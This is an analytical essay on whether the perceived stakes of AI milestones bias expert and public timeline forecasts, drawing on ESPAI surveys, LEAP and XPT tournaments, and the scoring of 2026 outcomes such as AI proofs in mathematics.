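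UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang that directly tested whether dates change perceived stakes. The 2,440 participants, all American adults, were randomly assigned to read that AI would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. Earlier dates did not generally make people more concerned about losing jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry, perhaps because people found it more believable.

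But the forecasts barely changed participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear, so the experiment can't show how people would feel if they believed an early date. It shows that announcing a date has little effect on the public, and leaves open whether researchers who do expect AI soon see higher stakes as a result.

### Who joins the field, and who answers

People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, and perhaps to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares groups in a later version of the dataset that Armstrong and Sotala used. The median forecast from people working on general AI was about two decades earlier than that from other AI researchers. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though that comparison relies on few forecasts. The statements made since 2000 include only 13 from people working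 on general AI and 16 from other AI researchers.

A 2012 survey shows a similar pattern. Müller and Bostrom collected 170 responses from several groups of experts, and the groups recruited at conferences on general AI gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Those groups supplied over 40% of the responses, so they strongly influenced the combined result.

Expertise could also explain the gap. People who work on general AI may know about promising methods that other researchers haven't followed. They may also be thinking wishfully or underestimating how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts favours selection as at least part of the explanation, because selection would make dates earlier among people working on general AI, whereas expertise could make them earlier or later. It treats the two decades as roughly the most that selection could account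 for.

A better test would be to ask computer science students when they expect general AI, before they specialise and again ten years later. If those who went on to work on general AI had already given earlier dates than their classmates, that would suggest that people who expect it sooner are more likely to enter the field. If the gap appeared only afterwards, the cause would be something about the work, such as what they learned or whom they worked with.

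Selection into the field can also create a link between stakes and dates where none existed. Imagine 100 people, of whom half expect AI soon and half expect it late. In each half, 25 think the stakes are high and 25 think they are low, so the two opinions are unrelated. Suppose everyone joins the field except the 25 who think AI is both distant and unimportant. Among those who join, half of the people who see high stakes expect AI late, but none of the people who see low stakes do. A survey of the field would find that people who see higher stakes tend to expect AI later, even though nobody's opinion of the stakes had influenced their date.

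### Underrating compound growth

Some forecasts are too late because of exponential growth bias, which is unrelated to stakes. It is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when each increase builds on the last. In 1990, for example, biologists planned to decode the human genome in 15 years, though they had decoded only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that rate the work would have taken thousands of years, but computers kept getting faster and the biologists finished in 13 years.

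This example appears in *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), which tested the bias on 455 Americans. Participants imagined depositing $1 in a bank and guessed, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. At 10% annual growth, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. When the money doubled every year, more than 90% guessed too low for both periods.

The errors look less extreme when converted to dates. A dollar that doubles every year becomes about $1.05 million after 20 years. The median error was $1.03 million, so a typical guess was around $20,000. The dollar would reach $20,000 in just over 14 years. Someone with the same intuition about a doubling trend in AI would predict that a milestone was 20 years away when it was 14 years away.

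This bias appears even in estimates about bank deposits, which people don't fear, but it could easily be mistaken for an effect of high stakes. The errors grow as people look further ahead, and radical milestones usually lie further ahead than modest ones. Forecasters would therefore place the most radical milestones too late by the most years, even if they gave no thought to the consequences.

It is less clear how much this bias affects AI forecasts. Meikle expected laypeople to give later dates than AI experts, but their median for AI able to do most human professions was 2040, compared with 2045 among experts, though the experts had answered several years earlier. Computing power can also compound without AI's abilities doing the same. And people can trust a compounding trend too much, as the historian Henry Adams did when he extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction. Fisher and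 Severini report that in 1909 he expected the rate of technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### A clean test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the stated consequences of one AI milestone and asks people when it will happen. *Anticipating AI*, a registered trial on beliefs about technological progress, was due to end in September 2026. Its organisers are keeping the design secret until the trial is complete, so it is unclear whether it varies the stakes.

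Two of Meikle's other experiments come closest. In the first, 639 participants rated how much they agreed with four predictions, such as that machines will be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. One group rated the predictions alone. A second group rated versions that added a pleasant consequence, such as people being free to pursue their passions, and a third rated versions that added an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 with pleasant consequences and 3.66 with unpleasant ones.

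The statement that participants rated included the consequence, so what looks like wishful thinking may be disagreement about the consequence. Someone could firmly expect the machines by 2060 and still disagree that they would cause mass unemployment. The second experiment, with 909 participants, also found less agreement with an unpleasant future (3.48) than with a pleasant one (4.09). But the two versions described different events, because the machines helped people do their jobs in the pleasant version and replaced them in the unpleasant one.

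A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same technical criterion, such as Ruth and Tomas's list of 1,000 tasks. Each participant would then read one of four sentences, chosen at random.

| | Wanted | Feared |
|---|---|---|
| **Small change** | Office workers would gain an hour of free time a week. | Office workers would lose an hour's pay a week. |
| **Large change** | Nobody would need to work, and everyone would be well off. | Nobody could find paid work, and most people would be poor. |

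Participants would estimate when the listed tasks will be completed, not when the consequence will occur. They would all receive the same figures for future research spending and assume that no government restricts the work, so neither spending nor restrictions could justify a difference in their dates. After giving their dates, they would say how hard they thought the tasks were, how much they wanted the outcome and whether they believed the sentence about consequences. These answers would help show whether some participants had imagined a harder test or dismissed the stakes.

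Forecasts in years are very uneven, with a few people answering 200 when most answer 20, so the analysis should compare the logarithms of the years. Let σ be the standard deviation of those logarithms and δ the difference to detect. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 1, about two-thirds of forecasts around a typical answer of 20 years lie between 7 and 54 years. A 20% shift, from 20 years to 24, makes δ equal to ln 1.2, or 0.18, and n comes to about 470.

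Four groups of 470 would total 1,880 people, fewer than answered the 2023 ESPAI. It would take twice as many people to test whether the gap between wanted and feared outcomes is 20% larger for large changes than for small ones. The organisers should also ask for the probability that the system completes the list within 10, 20 and 50 years, because an answer of "never" has no logarithm, and dropping those answers could hide the strongest reactions.

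A much smaller experiment, with 100 people in each group, could easily miss an important effect. The shift would have to be nearly 50%, or about ten years on a 20-year forecast, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

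## The same machine described by different consequences: what survey wording shows

The ESPAI has come close, by accident, to varying the consequences of a single AI milestone. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every job. The dates for jobs are about seventy to a hundred years later.

### One machine, two dates

HLMI and FAOL both require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. HLMI applies this standard to every task and FAOL to every occupation, and both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption. Grace and colleagues report the medians below, and the last column compares the waits measured from the year of each survey.

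| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (1,714 for HLMI, 774 for FAOL) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

The gap is odd because an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so FAOL can't be less likely than HLMI by any date, and its median can't be later. If anything, FAOL should come first, since "every task" might include tasks that aren't part of any existing job.

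The gap also appears in the raw 2023 data that Adamczewski analysed, so averaging the answers didn't create it. The median respondent asked to name a year for a 50% chance put HLMI 20 years away and FAOL 70 years away. Respondents asked for probabilities gave, on average, a 35% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 12% chance of FAOL. With a constant yearly chance, those probabilities correspond to medians of about 33 and 106 years. The gap is large in probabilities as well as in dates, so it isn't just a small difference that looks bigger because the event is far away.

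### The argument that stakes cause the gap

"Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a technical achievement. If radical change feels remote, or if people resist expecting what they dread, respondents should give FAOL the later date. Those who answered the FAOL question had also just estimated when machines could replace AI researchers, which may have made the threat feel personal.

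Respondents' experience of their own fields also makes the FAOL forecast look like the outlier. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they began working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI and far from the 93-year forecast for FAOL.

But HLMI is high-stakes too. A machine that does everything better and more cheaply than human workers threatens the same jobs whatever it is called, and AI researchers presumably realise this. Nobody measured how radical or frightening respondents found each question, so we don't know whether the perceived stakes differed much.

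The change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 doesn't support the argument either. ChatGPT and two widely signed letters warning about AI appeared in that period. If greater alarm made people especially reluctant to predict the end of human jobs, the expected wait for FAOL should have grown relative to the wait for HLMI, but both fell by roughly a third. This is a weak test, because the same events may have made HLMI more alarming too.

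### What else differs between the questions

Some respondents may think a job is more than its tasks. A lawyer has to notice which task matters and take responsibility for the result, and a respondent might picture HLMI as a large set of separate tools that can't do this. But if mentioning jobs were enough to produce very late dates, other surveys that mention jobs should also produce them.

Perceived stakes mostly don't distort AI timeline forecasts. Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey defined HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", according to the questionnaire reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Respondents' median date was 2040. A later survey by Walsh was mainly about which occupations automation threatened, but it also asked about HLMI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that his two groups of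 experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061, about the same as the 2016 ESPAI date for HLMI.

These comparisons are rough because "most professions" is an easier threshold than all of them, and because the results depend heavily on who is surveyed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of a group of mostly junior AI professionals expected HLMI by 2030, although the definition was the same as in the ESPAI.

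Both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption, but they specify this in only four words, which a busy person could easily miss. Sarma and colleagues misread FAOL as a question about adoption, so some respondents probably did too. Electricity took two to four decades to raise factory productivity, and a similar delay would account for between about a third and three-fifths of the 2023 gap.

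**Physical work.** "Every task" includes plumbing, but a software researcher may think first of computer work. Epoch AI describes the HLMI definition as "seemingly including robotics", so the wording evidently leaves some doubt. Respondents to the FAOL question had just been thinking about truck drivers and surgeons. If they imagined robots and the HLMI respondents didn't, they were forecasting a harder event, and a later date was reasonable. But it's hard to explain a seventy-year gap this way, since respondents in 2023 gave machines at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years.

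The FAOL question broke the event into parts. Respondents first estimated when four occupations would be automated. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Nobody asked the HLMI respondents to look for the hardest task.

This could matter a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks of ten difficult occupations, each with a constant yearly chance of becoming automatable and a median of 24 years, and treats them as independent. The chance that all ten are automatable within t years is

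(1 − 0.5^(t/24))^10

which reaches one half after about 94 years. The actual forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The close match is a coincidence, and the occupations wouldn't really be independent, since a machine that could replace surgeons would probably be good at much else. But simply thinking about the parts separately can produce a gap of this size, with no feelings about the consequences.

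It also isn't clear which group is mistaken. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so respondents who were asked about it should have considered the hardest tasks too, and their dates may be too early.

Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. If the FAOL respondents saw a one-in-five chance that a disaster would prevent full automation forever, and a constant yearly chance of it otherwise, a 24-year median would become 34 years.

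### How much could be due to stakes?

Another ESPAI question gives some idea of how much of the gap respondents would defend. The median answers were a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years.

If the yearly chance is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 60% after 30 years, the median delay is about 23 years. Adding that uncertain delay to an uncertain wait for HLMI, with a median of 24 years, gives an overall median of about 56 years, or roughly 2080. This is 33 years after the HLMI date, but for a more demanding event than FAOL, which doesn't require machines to be *vastly* better. So respondents seem to expect a delay that could explain up to about half of the 69-year gap. The rest, 36 years or more, appears only with the FAOL wording and the questions leading up to it. The calculation is crude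 because it treats the typical answers to two questions as one person's opinion.

Stakes are only one possible explanation for those remaining years. The experiments on shocks, losses and poisoned apples implied shifts of no more than about five years in a 20-year forecast, which is proportionally six years on the HLMI forecast. Even Kanten's largest effect, a 60% increase in estimates of working time, would add only about 14 years, or a fifth of the gap. The end of all human jobs is a bigger prospect than anything in a laboratory, but Engelmann and colleagues found that making a loss fifty times larger hardly increased wishful thinking.

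The spread of answers also looks more like confusion or deep disagreement than a mild bias that everyone shares. Adamczewski found that FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 split into two groups, one giving probabilities near zero and the other near 100%, while HLMI forecasts did not split so strongly. On average, people put a 50% chance of FAOL 784,000 years away, so a few must have written enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never". Some of them may have dismissed full automation because it seemed too radical, which would be a stakes effect. But we would also expect two groups if people had read the question in two different ways.

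On this evidence, stakes probably account for not much more than a fifth of the gap and could account for none of it. A proper estimate would require an experiment that keeps the milestone identical.

Adamczewski responds to the gap by combining the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that people report the HLMI results far more often than the FAOL results. Readers who know only the earlier date will overestimate researchers' confidence in early automation.

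### Dates and probabilities

A change to the question that has no connection to stakes shifts forecasts by a factor of about two. People give later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it reaches a certain probability. This makes it less surprising that wording could produce a factor of nearly four.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, measured this in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. For the main forecast, 289 people estimated when machines would collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The survey used the same two formats as the ESPAI, and timelines were 57% shorter among those who supplied years, so a 40-year wait would become about 17 years. In an analysis that included both personal characteristics and survey features,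 question format was the only significant predictor.

The effect on HLMI forecasts in the 2023 ESPAI was similar in size. AI Impacts (2017) also reports it among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, so it isn't limited to experts. AI Impacts doesn't know which format gives more reliable answers.

Among ESPAI respondents who gave probabilities for retail sales, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Among those who gave years, about 85% put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier, so the first group's median forecast would have been unusually late in the second group.

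This format effect can't have caused the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because respondents to each question used both formats. It is still a useful comparison, since two unrelated wording effects that each doubled the wait would together quadruple it, slightly more than the gap in 2023.

Wording can have even larger effects on estimates of small probabilities, without any change in the stakes. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

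### More demanding milestones

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, forecast dates get later as milestones become more extreme, as we would expect if radical events seem remote. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee received 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in 2018. Respondents forecast when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks people do for pay, at least as well as a typical human. "Narrow" means many separate systems could do the tasks between them, and "broad" means a single algorithm could be used for all of them.

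| Share of paid tasks | Type of system | Median years to a 10% chance | Median years to a 50% chance | Median years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | Broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | Broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The later dates further down the table are not evidence of distortion. Doing 99% of tasks requires everything that doing 90% requires and more, so even a forecaster who never thought about unemployment should give it a later date. The survey also did not use the terms "transformative AI" or "AGI", and its questions described what the systems could do rather than what would happen to society.

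The table helps explain the ESPAI puzzle. Moving from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the median forecast for narrow systems, from 25 to 50 years, so respondents thought the last few tasks would be very hard. Doing every task should take even longer, yet the 2016 ESPAI median for HLMI was only 45 years. Perhaps people who read "every task" think of nearly every task, while people who have just named the job they expect to be automated last take "all occupations" literally.

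More respondents also ruled out the 99% levels than the 50% level. The researchers counted five respondents' answers as "never" for the 50% level, compared with 15 for each of the 99% levels. Again, this could be because the last few tasks seem impossible or because a world without human work seems impossible.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their main group, asked about "more than 90%" of tasks, gave a median of 2060. Another 49 researchers, who had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI and were again asked about "every task", gave 2076. This second group was small, and its median in 2016 had been 2062, so the 16-year difference may be due as much to chance or a change of mind as to the stricter definition.

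### Large consequences without a late date

The LEAP forecasts from spring 2026 seem to go against the idea that large consequences feel remote. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture (level 9 or 10 on the Technological Richter Scale). They were more cautious about AGI, with a conditional median of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same condition, which makes the overall chance about 20%.

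Experts therefore considered an enormous effect on the world more likely than the technical milestone, at about the same date. If magnitude made events feel far away, we might expect the reverse. But the comparison is imperfect, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. The AGI definition is also strict, and a majority of the panel has to accept that AI has met it. Experts may reasonably think AI could matter as much as agriculture without outperforming top professionals in every non-physical occupation.

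The public seems to expect slower progress than experts and superforecasters do even on modest technical milestones, so a late date from the public doesn't show that high stakes are to blame. In the same wave, panellists forecast when an AI model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, though nothing in the milestone's description is utopian or frightening.

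### A share of votes or a probability?

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, also described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots could unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels, outdo any freelance software engineer and do years of research in months or days. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

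But panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that this percentage differs from the scenario's probability, as a candidate's share of the vote differs from her chance of winning. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 30%, but that isn't her probability of rapid progress.

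For example, suppose a panellist gives a 10% chance to a future that obviously fits the rapid scenario, in which 80% of the panel would choose it. Suppose she also thinks that in any other future, one panellist in six would choose it anyway. The share she should expect is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 16.7% ≈ 23%

Her answer would match the published average, although her probability of obviously rapid progress is less than half as high.

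The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the mistake and now writes in the report that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, according to a comment on its post *Introducing LEAP*. The institute also reworded the post. The commenter gives much of the credit to a blogger called titotal, who also published a full explanation of the error.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress and that panellists had no option for less. Calling it "slow" might also have made them think that much progress was the least they should expect. A member of the institute's staff replied that panellists only had to choose the *best* match, so the slow scenario covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario's level. This defence is fair, but it makes the answers harder to interpret,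 because people who disagree about what AI can do today may choose the same scenario for different reasons.

### Doubting the consequences rather than the machine

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios more informatively. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. Respondents had to take the capability for granted, so their doubts about whether it would arrive shouldn't affect the second set of forecasts.

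Economists gave an average probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, so most of them weren't dismissing the technology. Yet they forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year assuming rapid progress, meaning AI is better than humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. With no assumption about AI, the median forecast across all groups was 2.5%.

About 62% of American adults now work or are looking for work. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, economists expected that share to be 59.2% in 2050 after slow AI progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. Assuming a machine that surpasses people at most tasks, rather than a useful assistant, therefore lowered their forecast for twenty years later by only about four percentage points. They were much less certain about the rapid scenario, for which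 the 10th and 90th percentiles were 45.5% and 61.0%.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This resembles the earlier finding of Rosenberg and colleagues, whose sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought AI would take centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future.

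These economists could be wrong about the consequences, perhaps because they rely too heavily on past technologies or find a world without work hard to take seriously. But their forecasts show how someone could expect the machine soon and its effects much later. An economist with these views might forecast HLMI for 2035. If she misread "full automation of labor" as a world in which people no longer work, she could forecast full automation for 2135 without contradicting herself.

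## Scored forecasts of AI progress: were the radical milestones missed by more?

Enough AI milestones have been reached, including some momentous ones, that we can compare forecasts with outcomes instead of with each other. If high stakes make forecasters predict later dates, momentous milestones should have arrived further ahead of forecast than ordinary ones. If forecasts for both kinds were too late by the same amount, the cause is probably something else, such as reliance on an old trend. If fear makes forecasters predict earlier dates, the people most worried about AI should have predicted the momentous milestones too early.

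Any comparison is rough, because nobody has a set of milestones that were all equally hard and equally far off when people made their forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants in the XPT made their forecasts shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

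| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad gold surprised both groups most. It is the most impressive of the four milestones, but it was probably also the hardest, and few people would expect a medal in a competition for schoolchildren to change society. The superforecasters gave the MMLU result only a 7.2% chance. A score on a multiple-choice exam is among the least dramatic AI milestones, so high stakes can't explain why they underestimated it.

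The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

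This is what we would see if people predicted what they hoped for. Most participants presumably wanted cheap green hydrogen, and many had mixed feelings about rapid AI progress. The contrast does rule out one simple explanation, that these forecasters underestimated (or overestimated) every technology. But it's weak evidence for hope:

- Nobody randomly assigned participants to want one technology and fear the other.
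- Green hydrogen and carbon capture need factories, permits and large amounts of capital. A language model's exam score can rise as soon as a company trains a better model. Forecasters who expected every technology to advance at a middling pace would make both errors without hoping for anything.
- Only two climate technologies are involved, so one piece of bad luck, such as high electricity prices, could account for a good part of the pattern.

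The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to believe in it, in which case their optimism would reflect selection into the field as much as wishful thinking.

Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

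The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with participants' views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If fear badly distorted judgement in general, the most worried participants should have scored worse. If fear only made them expect AI sooner, they should have scored better on the AI questions, since AI progressed faster than expected. Neither pattern appeared in the overall scores, but only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so an effect confined to those could easily have gone unnoticed.

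### Famous problems in mathematics

No XPT question resolved so far concerns anything as momentous as the events of autumn 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled another, by showing that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. A computer had checked the proof, and Quanta Magazine called it by far the most important an AI model had produced. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer has checked that proof too.

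Hardly anyone had expected either result so soon.

- In the December 2024 ESPAI, the median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.
- In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 20.4% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave 20.5%. For 2040 the experts' median was 60%, though a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.
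- On the forecasting website Metaculus, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.
- Another Metaculus question asked when anyone, human or machine, would settle the Riemann hypothesis. Days before the announcement the central estimate was 2035, as Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

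The Metaculus date had already moved a long way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it was in the 2040s in July 2026. He warns that many users don't update their forecasts, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but well after 2026.

Forecasts made just before an event also look worse than they are. Even a forecaster whose median date was one year away would have given the event about a 1.3% chance of happening in the following week.

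Forecasters found it easier to imagine AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem than to imagine it happening soon. In November 2025, on isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question, they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, whenever that happened. Their mistake was mostly about timing. A feeling that the milestone was far off would produce that mistake, but so would an ordinary underestimate of how fast AI was improving.

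The markets on P versus NP, another of the problems, fit the second explanation better. The problem is, roughly, whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the odds in real-money markets of somebody settling it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week of the Riemann announcement. He thinks 5% was too low and the jump too large. A proof would have had the same consequences before and after the announcement, so the price moved because of evidence about AI's ability.

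### What counts as solving one

It is too early to mark the LEAP forecasts wrong. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the question resolves to "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solvers probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

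The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* set three conditions that must be met before the institute will consider a solution. A suitable outlet must have published it, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute could not consider a proof published in late 2026 before late 2028.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this when making his own forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he gave only 2% for the end of 2027 because the two-year rule made that date nearly impossible to meet. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% was based almost entirely on the rule rather than on his view of AI, and the same may be true of other panellists' low figures for 2027.

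On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve to "no", even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. Todd gave 7% for the same date and now calls this "woefully off", but it may turn out to be quite a good forecast under the official resolution.

The LEAP rules could be read more loosely, because they mention reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute and don't explicitly require it to award a prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". But it also said that reaching the required human understanding of the proof would be arduous, and it defended the institute's unhurried evaluation of solutions. The institute had described the Navier-Stokes problem as "apparently" settled in September, according to the reference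 site MathWorld, but still lists it as active. The LEAP organisers would have to decide whether any of this is enough, and for now it seems safer to treat the question as open.

The 2030 deadline may be close as well. Mayland points out that seven years passed between publication of the Poincaré proof and the institute's announcement that the solver had met the conditions.

A forecaster who gave a late date because of the two-year rule was reasoning well. The institute is slow partly because so much prestige depends on the result, so this is a small example of high stakes justifying a later date. The ESPAI median of 2054 is a better measure of opinions about AI itself, if respondents were thinking of the mathematics rather than the prize.

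### Benchmarks, revenue and jobs

Forecasts of less dramatic developments were also too low. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he scored his own forecasts and other people's.

FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems with known answers, many of which would take a mathematics PhD student days. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030, and 23% of experts expected 90% or more by then. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The public's median forecast for 2030 was lower than the experts', at 50%, though AI progress on a mathematics test threatens few members of the public.

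The result was similar on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks AI can handle by the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026, LEAP panellists forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

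Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July. Of his own forecasts, Todd thinks the one for revenue may prove too high. His median was $225 billion for all the leading AI companies by the end of the year.

In contrast, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Large economic effects would be the biggest change for most people. However, little effect by 2026 was an easy forecast to get right if companies need years to reorganise around a new technology. The more interesting forecasts can't be scored yet. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert expects American white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030,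 compared with 6.8% if past trends continued.

### Error and magnitude

The table lists these forecasts roughly in order of how much each predicted event would change the world. The order is a judgement, since no one asked the forecasters how high they thought the stakes were.

| Event | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 3-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | End of 2026 (public, spring 2026) | By 8 May 2026 | Over 7 months late |
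| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro | End of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least a year late |
| 75% on FrontierMath | End of 2030 (LEAP experts, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 | Over 4 years late |
| $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months late |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s (Metaculus, July 2026) | November 2026 | At least 13 years late |
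| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 (ESPAI, December 2024) | September 2026 | About 28 years late |
| Large effects on GDP and jobs | Not by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None by October 2026 | None |

Forecasts were months or a few years too late for test scores and revenue, and decades too late for the great problems of mathematics. Apart from the last row, the results seem to support a stakes effect, but there are several reasons to expect the same pattern without one.

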